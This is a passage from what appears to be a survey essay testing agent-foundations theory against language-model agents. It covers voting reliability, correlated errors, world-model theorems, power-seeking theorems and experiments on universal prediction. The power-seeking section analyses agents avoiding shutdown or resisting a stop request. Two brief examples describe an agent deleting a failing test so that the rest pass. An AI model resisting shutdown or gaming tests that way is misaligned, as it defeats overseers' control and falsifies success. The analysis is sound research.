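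In simulations on random networks of 200 to 5,000 claims, the unresolved share, averaged over 30 networks for each setting, stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the prediction. Individual networks deviated more, especially small ones, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points in one setting with 200 claims. The simulations included no language models. Operators of a real system could estimate most of the theory's parameters by counting timeouts, missing verdicts and unusable messages in its logs. They would also have to audit a sample of the verdicts, because the theory applies only if confident mistakes, such as a test suite passing faulty code, are negligible. The theory also excludes correlated failures, such as two agents built on the same model failing on the same claim.

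### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested step-by-step voting with real model calls on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each step, the system sampled answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other.

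If each answer is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a task of $s$ steps succeeds with probability

$$\left(1+\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

This assumes the worst case, in which all wrong answers to a step are the same. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate on a sample of steps and calculated that $k=3$ would give at least a 95% chance of success, and the system then made every move correctly.

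The evidence on whether errors are independent is mixed. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step failed both times. If about one answer in a thousand is wrong, this makes it unlikely that half the errors were shared. But if a tenth were shared, the chance of no step failing twice would still be better than one in three. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were badly formatted or too long removed some of these double errors.

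For this kind of task, the formula comes close to a bridging result. It applies to a real model in a scaffold, uses an error rate for the model that testers can measure, and predicts whether the system will finish. But the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and the steps were all much alike. A single step that the model usually got wrong would probably have ruined the run, because the wrong answer would have won the vote. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet known which tasks are hard to divide this finely.

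### How correlated real errors are

Voting helps on some tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking the majority answer from several sampled solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. It attributes the gain to different attempts going wrong in different places.

On other tasks, models make the same mistakes. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek voted on trading signals. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. The errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, and the best single model on 90.5%.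 At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Running one model repeatedly can be even less useful. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual voters would vote, and Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for over 99% of voters. In *Model Capability Dominates*, giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not make the errors more varied.

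A correlation between pairs of models also doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are wrong together a quarter of the time. All three might then be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a system that returns one of its members' answers must fail at least as often as all its members fail together. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 models studied failed on 5.2% of the problems, while statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1% to 2.6%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and some of these could be mistakes in the answer key, which would count against every model at once.

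Designers can also account for the dependence between errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model with correlated errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model predicted losses on new items and helped choose how many votes to require when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are not equally harmful. When errors are positively correlated, however, some error remains no matter how large the committee is.

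### When added components interfere

These calculations also assume that a component's error rate stays the same whatever else is in the scaffold. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested this with five common components: planning instructions, tools, a working memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. The main experiment ran all 32 combinations on 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles.

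| Model and benchmark | Tools alone | Best smaller set | All five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.233 | 0.233 (tools alone) | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.441 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 0.396 | about 0.40 | 0.398 |

The GSM8K scores are shares of correct answers, and the HotpotQA scores measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Only the first row averages ten runs. For the other rows, Liu tried many combinations once each and picked the best, which exaggerates its lead. The strongest model showed almost no interference, so interference may be even smaller for today's best models.

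A formula that adds up a fixed effect for each component explained 92% of the variation between the 32 scores of the 8B model on HotpotQA. Much of this comes from the tools component, because agents without tools also lacked the standard command for submitting an answer. Liu also reports components that raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others. Structured reasoning lowered the score when added to tools alone, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when added to tools, planning and reflection. That increase comes from a single run, and the resulting four-component agent averaged 0.170 over ten runs.

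Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence that components interact, using *AgentSpec*, which they built to swap agent components under controlled conditions. On a simulated delivery job, a better memory module raised the hourly profit of a GPT-5 mini agent from 8.54 to 30.67 with one reasoning method and from 6.18 to 26.78 with another. With a third method, the effect was weaker and less consistent, so the memory's value depended on the reasoning method that used it. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, each call received only the information needed for one move, and error rates stayed stable as the puzzle grew. Separating contexts like this can make a fixed error rate a more realistic assumption, but only for tasks that can be divided into such pieces.

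All of these models take the task and the measure of success as given. If three calls agree to delete a failing test and the remaining tests pass, a system that measures success by passing tests will record a success. A reliability formula can predict how often that happens, but it has no term for the goal of the system as a whole.

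## Theorems that assume competence instead of rationality

The reliability formulas calculate how often a whole task will succeed from how often a model call does. Another group of theorems also starts from success rates, but derives what an agent must know about its environment to achieve them. These theorems assume only that the agent performs well enough on a specified set of goals, not that it has a Bayesian prior, consistent preferences or any particular architecture.

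*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this work to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the old theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller is deterministic. Even a controller that takes the same action in every state is deterministic. Their own theorem concerns agents that can achieve many different goals.

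### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The environment in this theorem has finitely many states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P$, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here means an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each specifying states to reach or actions to take now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can offer alternative sequences, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and then reporting the fault. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed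 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a software test fails at random 30% of the time. The agent meets the goal if it presses button A and the test then fails at most $k$ times in 50 runs, or if it presses button B and the test then fails more than $k$ times in 50 runs. The agent has to commit to one alternative with its first action, before it has run the test.

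| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ failures | Chance of more than $k$ failures | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 33% | 67% | B |
| 14 | 45% | 55% | B |
| 15 | 57% | 43% | A |
| 16 | 68% | 32% | A |

An optimal agent switches from B to A at $k=15$, which gives an estimate of 15/50, or 30%. An agent with $\delta=0.1$ has to switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button would lower its chance of success by more than a tenth. An agent with $\delta=0.5$ could switch at 14, 15 or 16, which would give an estimate between 28% and 32%.

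Each run of the test counts as two sub-goals and the button as one, so this goal has a depth of 101. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the general bound on the error is about 0.07 for $P=0.5$ and about 0.015 for $P=0.01$. The second figure is larger than the probability, so the agent may treat a one-in-a-hundred outcome as impossible, which matters for safety if that outcome is a corrupted backup. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that probability would take goals with a depth of about 22,000. If $P$ is exactly 0 or 1, the bound is zero.

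An agent with a high failure rate can still have an accurate model. With $\delta=0.99$, an agent may succeed only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so for goals up to a depth of about 9,000, the bound for $P=0.5$ is again 0.07. The agent also doesn't have to be good at every goal of a given depth, since the proof uses only the either-or goals.

The result fails for short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the next state. To be optimal, such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the state it wants. If every action has the same chance of success, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 10% or 90%. Richens and colleagues prove that no bound on the transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent.

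In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that doing without a model can't be a shortcut to general agents, at least for goals with several steps. They add that if nobody can learn in advance how some part of the world works, no agent can guarantee success there on long goals without learning as it goes.

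They tested the extraction method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to these agents. Using goals deeper than 100 hardly improved the estimates, presumably because the remaining error was in the agents' own knowledge.

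These agents planned with explicit world models, although the extraction method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that an agent has. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent built without a model must have acquired one.

### Random policies, hidden states and average performance

The original proof requires a deterministic agent and a fully visible environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions but gets weaker guarantees. For agents that choose at random, $\delta$ must be below 1/2. An agent that chose between A and B by coin toss would have at least half the best achievable chance of success on every either-or goal, yet its choices would contain no information about the test. The error bound is also larger. With 50 runs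 and $\delta=0.1$, it is about 0.12 for $P=0.5$ and 0.05 for $P=0.01$, and it no longer falls to zero when an outcome is certain.

The result for hidden states is odder, because even an agent that sees the same thing in every state must know the transition probabilities if it performs well enough. Such an agent can perform well because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first action, it can move at random until it has happened to take the right action in the right state 50 times, and it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can see, an agent in such a world could be optimal and know nothing about the transitions. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

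Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "at most 15 failures in 50 runs" stands for a huge number of alternative sequences. The new goals have only two alternatives, such as 15 failures in a row or 50 passes in a row, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper. But if each run has a 30% chance of failure, an agent that picks the better alternative succeeds only about twice in 100 million attempts, so a tester could never measure its failure rate on such goals by watching it try.

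A bound that holds for every goal is a demanding assumption to make about a real agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over the either-or goals, and it allows the agent to choose at random. Under this weaker assumption, deeper goals can't reduce the bound on the average error to zero. If the average failure rate is 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.1.

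When the true state is hidden, Nayebi replaces goals about it with bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Simple bets show only which result the agent considers more likely. To find out how likely the agent considers a result, a tester can offer a choice between betting on it and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. With ten different lotteries and an average failure rate of 1%, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15. Nayebi suggests that this method could work for the most capable current agents in open-ended settings.

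Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory. Suppose two coding sessions end with the same message, but a database update has already run in only one of them. The next command has an 80% chance of working in that session and a 20% chance in the other. If the scaffold compacts both histories into the same summary, the agent must make the same bet in both on whether the command will work. Its chance of success is then on average at least 37.5% below the best achievable. A tester could construct such pairs for a real language-model agent, so the theorem applies to it directly. But the theorem establishes only the modest conclusion that an agent can't use information it has lost.

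*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to actions that are feasible in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. It also allows the agent to miss its performance target on some tasks. If the agent is within 0.1 of the best achievable chance of success on at least 95% of tasks with up to 100 steps, the chance that a recovered probability is off by more than about 0.105 is under 3%. This assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which they won't be if a language model repeatedly misunderstands the same tool.

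In their experiments, a language model predicted the results of moving blocks with a simulated robot arm, and a separate search procedure used the predictions to plan. With three blocks, searching over feasible actions led to a policy that finished the task in five steps on average, while the policy from searching over all actions never finished within ten. The comparison covers only four random seeds. It supports using a language model as a partial world model, but it doesn't test the theorem, because it doesn't extract a world model from an agent's choices.

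The theorems also recover less than a full understanding of the environment. Nayebi shows that an agent can know the probability of every result of every action and still be unable to say what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. Richens and colleagues add that these probabilities may not determine which of two features of a state causes the other. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a wide range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. An agent needs less knowledge to pursue new goals in a fixed environment.

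### Power-seeking without optimality

The theorems on power-seeking first assumed an ideal agent, and later papers replaced its idealizations one by one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that maximize reward perfectly in a finite environment they fully know. It defines the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could get from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

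Suppose an agent can go left, where it shuts down, or right, where it can choose among three other outcomes. Each outcome lasts forever, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, going left is worth 1/2 on average. Going right is worth 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers, so the state on the right has more power.

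The main argument doesn't depend on that choice of random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them and another outcome does in the other 18, so an optimal agent goes right in three quarters of the cases. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with this kind of symmetry, at least as many arrangements of rewards favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. They give the example of Pac-Man, where death leads to a single final state and survival keeps thousands of others available.

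The theorem has exceptions even for optimal agents. In some environments, reaching the state with the most power is a detour under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting arrangements gives each one equal weight, whereas developers try to choose a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward the wrong kind of power-seeking.

Perfect optimality was the first idealization to be dropped. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a version of the power-seeking results for policies within a small margin of optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) doesn't require the agent to maximize anything. It covers any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. Given a larger and a smaller set of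 outcomes, the procedure is retargetable if, whenever a setting of the parameter makes it favour the smaller set, rearranging that setting makes it favour the larger one. If there are $n$ such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

In the example, $n$ is 3, because the reward for shutdown can be swapped with the reward for any of the other three outcomes. An agent that picks the best outcome 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time is retargetable, and it favours shutdown in the same 6 arrangements as the optimal agent. An agent that shuts down whatever the rewards are is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

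The theorem also covers an agent that picks one of the four outcomes at random, which goes right 75% of the time too. So the result requires neither competence nor a goal, and "seeking" power here means little more than ending up in the larger set. The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If the modeller merged the three outcomes on the right into one called "still running", the ratio would be one to one.

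In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to trained agents. They assumed that training gives an agent some goal consistent with all the rewards it received. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown the first time it has the choice. The result depends on which goals training leaves possible. If training established that shutdown on request is worth more than anything else, it would rule out rearrangements that lower the value of shutdown, and the count would not apply.

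This version still assumes that the trained agent pursues a goal. Turner and Tadepalli, like Levine, warn against assuming that this goal is the training reward. But they speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to direct them to many tasks.

### Applying the theorems to a language-model agent

A tester could give a coding agent the either-or goals in a sentence or two. But the theorem applies to the agent's first action, and a sensible coding agent would run the unfamiliar test a few times before pressing either button. The tester could instead let the agent explore first, then ask the questions with the results in its context. The theorem would then apply to the model together with that record, and the tester could use it to check whether the agent had learned the right probabilities from its context.

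The failure bound is harder to check, because the tester would have to let the agent carry out the 50 runs many times to find out how often it succeeds. Those runs would show directly how often the test fails, so the method is more useful for finding out what the agent knows than for learning about the environment. It also covers only one transition at a time, and even 1,000 bits of files can be in $2^{1000}$ different states. A tester could check a few transitions that matter, but could not recover a complete world model.

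The environment is a worse fit. A computer has a finite number of states, but the agent sees only the files it opens. Websites change and colleagues edit the same code, so transition probabilities don't stay fixed unless the modeller includes the websites and colleagues in the state. The agent also can't get from every state to every other, since it can't unsend an email or restore a file that has no backup. A test environment that can be reset would meet these conditions much more closely than ordinary use does.

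Even where the conditions hold, "contains a world model" is a claim about the information in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A lookup table that listed the right button for every either-or goal would count as containing a world model. Something in the agent must carry the information, but it need not be a simulation or be in the network. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the parts of a world model in current agents are usually spread across prompts, weights, stored data, tools and the scaffold's code.

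In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. One kind of training rewarded the model for predicting the results of its actions, and the other rewarded it for completing tasks. On tasks unlike those in training, the model succeeded 15.6% of the time before this training. Its success rate rose to 31.8% with prediction training alone, 71.9% with task training alone, and 81.8% with prediction training followed by task training.

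Xu and colleagues then compared how the two kinds of training had changed the weights. The changes responded to many of the same input features but affected largely different outputs. When they removed the part of the task-training changes that overlapped with the main output directions of the prediction-training changes, performance didn't fall. Predicting what an action will do and choosing the action therefore seem to be partly separate in this network, which the agent's choices alone could not reveal. These results describe what training changed, but they don't locate a world model in the network.

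The power-seeking theorem is easier to apply, because a language-model agent is retargetable through its instructions. A tester could write four requests, one to stop immediately and three to produce different reports. An agent that follows instructions will keep running for three of the four. This satisfies the definition, anyone can check it, and the conclusion concerns what the agent will do. The theorem comes close to a bridging result, but its prediction is harmless and unsurprising. It gives the proportion of requests for which the agent keeps running and doesn't show that the agent would resist the request to stop. Predicting resistance would require knowing whether the agent has goals of its own that could outweigh its instructions, which would require a way to measure how goal-directed it is.

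## Experiments that test language models against universal prediction

Alex_Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the theory of agents as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it studies something real almost entirely by mathematical means. In a comment on the essay, Nate Showell compared the field to string theory. He doubted that its ideal models were relevant because, he wrote, researchers had persistently failed to connect them with real systems. Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work he didn't have one yet, and he thought it might take a few more years.

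Cole Wyeth, who proved the results on joint AIXI with Hutter, answered Showell with a prediction that an experiment seemed to confirm. He had expected language models to do reasonably well at predicting sequences from the universal distribution, which Solomonoff's mixture defines, without training on such sequences. Wyeth called the connection "very loose". He also did not specify a score that would have counted as failure, so whether the prediction succeeded depends on what the models are compared with.

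### Networks trained on random programs

Nobody can compute the universal distribution, but sampling from it is simple in principle and only requires feeding random bits to a universal computer and recording what it prints. *Learning Universal Predictors* generates training data this way. Its computer has seven instructions, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number stored there, form loops and print. Each random program runs for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and prints at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Neural networks then train on the output with ordinary log loss.

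A network that minimized this loss perfectly would approach a normalized form of Solomonoff's mixture as the limits on program length, running time and data grew. The paper calls the assumptions behind this step unrealistic and the conclusion tautological. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the sampler picks certain instructions more often, which raises the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. The paper also proves that the resulting mixture is still universal under mild conditions, mainly that every program keeps some probability.

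The exact mixture wasn't available, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss. As in Solomonoff's guarantee, if a program of $\ell$ bits prints a sequence, the mixture loses at most $\ell$ bits on it. With seven equally likely instructions, a ten-instruction program is about 28 bits long. Guessing uniformly would lose 1,046 bits on a sequence of 256 symbols. On average, all the networks did better than the bound, although they never saw the programs. Larger networks generally did better, and the outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. But the exact mixture also beats the bound, by an unknown margin, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the mixture.

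The transformers trained on random programs gained a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Pretraining on similar data also apparently improved later prediction of text in work by Peter Bloem (2025), which Wyeth mentioned but had not yet looked into. Both findings suggest that random programs contain patterns that are useful on other data. Wyeth's prediction concerns transfer in the opposite direction, from human text to random programs.

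### Language models without extra training

The experiment behind Wyeth's reply used GPT-2, a family of small language models from 2019. The models received 10,000 binary sequences from an adapted version of the same generator, written as digits separated by commas. Only their probabilities for 0 and 1 counted, rescaled to add up to one. The comparison included a transformer trained on such sequences and several context-tree models, which predict each symbol from the last few.

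The specially trained transformer had the lowest total loss, but not by much, and every GPT-2 model easily beat the context-tree models. This is some support for the prediction, since GPT-2 was not trained to continue the output of random programs. The support is limited because the experiment was a one-week project and the specially trained transformer had about a tenth of the training steps used in the original study. Larger GPT-2 models also did not consistently do better than smaller ones, though one would expect them to if better language models were also better approximations of universal prediction.

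In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked whether in-context learning depends on human language. They compared Qwen3, a family of language models, with Evo2, a family trained to predict the next letter of DNA. Each prompt gave examples of a hidden rule for changing one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing it or flipping every bit. The 100 rules came from 30 basic operations, used alone or in pairs. The prompts represented the bits as two random digits for Qwen3 and two random DNA letters for Evo2.

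In both families, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. Evo2 gained more from extra examples, and Qwen3 gained more from larger model size. Evo2 was best at copying and local changes, while Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on one particular bit or on a summary of the whole string. The largest models in the two families used similar amounts of training computation, so the experiment is good evidence that large-scale prediction of non-linguistic data can produce in-context learning.

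A score for exact answers is weaker evidence for universal prediction because it records only the model's first choice. Suppose every example input has more ones than zeros, and every output is 11111111. The rule might be "always print ones" or "print whichever bit is more common". A universal predictor would give more weight to the rule with the shorter program but keep some weight on the other. The score can't show whether the model divides its weight this way.

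### What low loss can show

A reader of the GPT-2 experiment suggested that almost any highly expressive system would get a good score. Suppose a learner has 30 binary settings, and a simple pattern needs specific values for 10 of them while a complicated one needs specific values for 20. Then $2^{20}$ combinations produce the simple pattern and only $2^{10}$ produce the complicated one, so a random guess is 1,024 times as likely to hit the simple one. Even a crude learner that tried random settings until one fitted the data would favour simple patterns in much the same way as Solomonoff's prior. On this view, the good score shows that the language model can express a wide range of patterns, but not that it searches through them as Solomonoff induction does.

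Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object to inferring from low loss that a model approximates Solomonoff induction. Log loss rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training data, and it contains no term that weights programs by length. They grant that a network could learn such a weighting anyway, but many predictors achieve low loss without it. The LZW compression algorithm, for example, shortens a file by storing repeated strings in a dictionary. It does well on repetitive data but barely compresses the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

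Their first experiment used 48 hidden rules that generate bits, including repeating patterns and recurrences. Each predictor saw 16 bits and then had to predict the next 64.

| Predictor | Bits predicted correctly | Log loss on the next bit | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on the 16 bits | 54% | 6.89 | 0% |
| Context-tree weighting | 54% | 0.81 | 2% |
| All fitting programs, weighted by length | 65% | 1.81 | 10% |
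| All fitting rules, weighted equally | 75% | 0.70 | 17% |

Context-tree weighting had a far lower loss than the transformer but predicted the continuation no better, which supports the claim that a predictor can compress better without being better at finding the rule. However, a tiny network trained on 16 bits is a poor proxy for a language model, and the two program-based predictors already had the true rule among their hypotheses. Weighting hypotheses equally beat weighting them by length on every measure, so the experiment shows the value of having the right hypotheses but does not support the length-based prior.

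### Measuring the distance from an exact mixture

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of pretrained language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They defined a class of 177,591 small programs that print the digits 0, 1 and 2, whose length-weighted mixture a computer can calculate exactly. "Print 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits to describe and "repeat 01" takes 6.17, so the first gets six times the weight of the second.

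The main test compared each model with a simple code that predicts the next digit only from how often each digit has appeared so far. A mixture that includes this code with weight 0.10 can never fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, behind it, by the same inequality that gives Solomonoff's guarantee. After 24 digits, every language model was further behind the code than this on its worst sequence. The gap was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst.

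The 3.32-bit limit depends on the weight of 0.10, which the researchers chose. A mixture that gave the counting code a weight of 1/1,000 could fall 10 bits behind that code and still be universal, as long as the gap stopped growing. Zenil and colleagues therefore followed some of the models for 256 digits. The gap settled between about 7 and 13 bits for three models, as it would for a mixture, but kept growing for three others.

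Even this result is hard to interpret, because the three models that settled also gave the most probability to tokens other than the three digits, and the test discards that probability before rescaling the rest. A related measure, of how the models' loss rises with program length, depended heavily on formatting. Putting a space after each digit moved one model from 2.47 to −1.74 on a scale where 0 matches the length-weighted mixture and 1 matches the counting code.

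In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran a larger comparison that included models as recent as GPT-5.6. Their test programs use five instructions: move left, move right, flip a bit, start a loop and end a loop. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions to calculate exact Bayesian predictions under a prior that favours short programs. In one task, a language model receives input–output examples from a hidden program and predicts the output for a new input. In the other, it receives a program's output one symbol at a time and predicts whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end.

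The exact predictor solved every task of the first kind after five examples. The language models averaged 62% after eight, and the best reached 92%. But the models that answered more accurately did not give more accurate probabilities. If the exact predictor gives an answer a probability of 60% and a language model gives it 99%, both choose the same answer, but the language model is far too confident. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the exact predictions than a rule that always gives 0, 1 and the end a probability of one third each.

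This does not mean that the models predicted worse than chance, because the researchers left out tasks with outputs shorter than three symbols, and the exact predictor doesn't account for this selection. After two symbols, it assigns an average probability of 82% to the sequence ending there, although no selected sequence does. Its loss on these sequences is 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the one-third rule, and about half of the language-model runs predicted the actual symbols better than the exact predictor did.

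Predictions about the end account for 89% of the gap in the second task. Formatting also affects these predictions. In one small model, marking the end with an x instead of a full stop halved the gap. When Ozelim and Zenil counted only the predictions of 0 and 1, the gap shrank to about a third of its original size, but 69 of 80 runs were still further from the exact predictor than the corresponding equal-odds rule was.

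The language models also switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the exact predictor did, which is harder to attribute to the choice of computer. They did so about once for every two tasks they learned to solve, and about a quarter of the tasks that a model had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer. The exact predictor did so once for every nine tasks it learned to solve, and always recovered. Because the examples contain no errors, each new one can only raise or preserve the probability of the true program, whatever the prior. A Bayesian predictor can still switch to a wrong answer while a rival program fits the data, so a different prior could produce more reversals than the exact predictor made. But no prior can produce one once all the remaining hypotheses agree on the answer.

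### The defenders' answer

Some researchers have argued that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues discuss a construction by Wan and Mei, which relies on the fact that a predictor can serve as a compressor. If a model gives a text a probability of $2^{-100}$, a standard coding method can store the text in about 100 bits, and a program that contains the model can restore it. Every text has such a program, and these programs together form part of Solomonoff's mixture. Lower loss makes the codes shorter, so these programs make up a larger part of the mixture.

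Zenil and colleagues point out that a growing part of the mixture may still be a negligible share of the whole. Wan and Mei's later version assumes that this part is already close to the full mixture, which is the point in dispute.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, thinks that earlier defences, including his own, compared language models with the wrong ideal. Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence and has no training stage. Joining all the training texts into one long sequence is a poor substitute, because their order may add information that has nothing to do with their source. Young instead starts with a mixture over universal computers $U_i$,

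$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x),$$

where $P_{U_i}$ is the Solomonoff prior for computer $U_i$ and $\mathcal H(U_i)$ is the weight of that computer. Each training text shifts weight towards the computers that made it likely. The total excess error over a dataset is at most the complexity of the process that generated it. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, the average over a million texts is at most 0.001 bits per text.

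Young also proves that these hierarchical mixtures form the same class as ordinary Solomonoff priors, and that they stay in that class after training on a dataset. A model trained on human text could therefore approximate a universal prior and still differ from the prior of Ozelim and Zenil's five-instruction computer. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that a trained model should be compared with an AIXI given the same data.

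The answer weakens the defenders' case, because they can explain almost any short-run failure by saying that the model uses a different universal computer. Changing the computer adds at most a constant to the total loss, but Ozelim and Zenil accept that their sequences of at most eight symbols can't rule out a large constant. Young's theorem describes an ideal that nobody can compute, and gives no reason to think gradient training comes close to it.

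### Telling the readings apart

Ozelim and Zenil tell the models only that a fixed program produced the data. They propose repeating the experiment with two more detailed prompts. The first would also describe the computer, the prior and the limits on program length, and the second would add how the tasks were selected. If the models' probabilities moved close to the exact ones, the original gap would have come mostly from different assumptions about what "a program" means. Otherwise, the models would be failing to carry out the inference even when given the assumptions.

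Zenil and colleagues propose using pairs of sequences that look equally random to ordinary compressors but differ in the length of the shortest program that prints them. A model that only picks up statistical regularities should do equally badly on both, while one that approximates universal prediction should eventually do better on the sequence with the shorter program, although finding that program might take a lot of computation. The programs would have to be unfamiliar, since a language model may have memorized well-known outputs such as the digits of π. Longer sequences would also help, because a universal predictor's total loss on the output of a deterministic program must eventually level off.

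Researchers may never be able to use output alone to distinguish universal prediction from the crude learner that guesses settings at random. If that learner keeps the first setting that fits the data exactly, its guesses follow the Bayesian posterior over settings, so its predictions, averaged over many attempts, match those of a Bayesian mixture. Researchers would have to examine a network's internal computation to tell which procedure it uses.

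This matters less for Showell's challenge than whether the theory of universal prediction can be used to forecast how well a model will predict. Wyeth made such a forecast only in a loose sense. A stronger forecast would specify a computer and a constant, and state that a particular model's excess loss will stay below that constant on long, unfamiliar sequences. Such a forecast could turn out to be wrong, and it would bring the theory much closer to a bridging result.

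These experiments test only AIXI's predictor, not the reward or the search over possible futures that its equation also includes, because they score models on sequences that continue the same way whatever the model does. Two agents with the same perfect predictor could still act differently. For example, an agent that maximizes the share of passing tests might delete a failing test, while one that maximizes the number of correct programs might not.

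## Tests for utility functions and goals in language models

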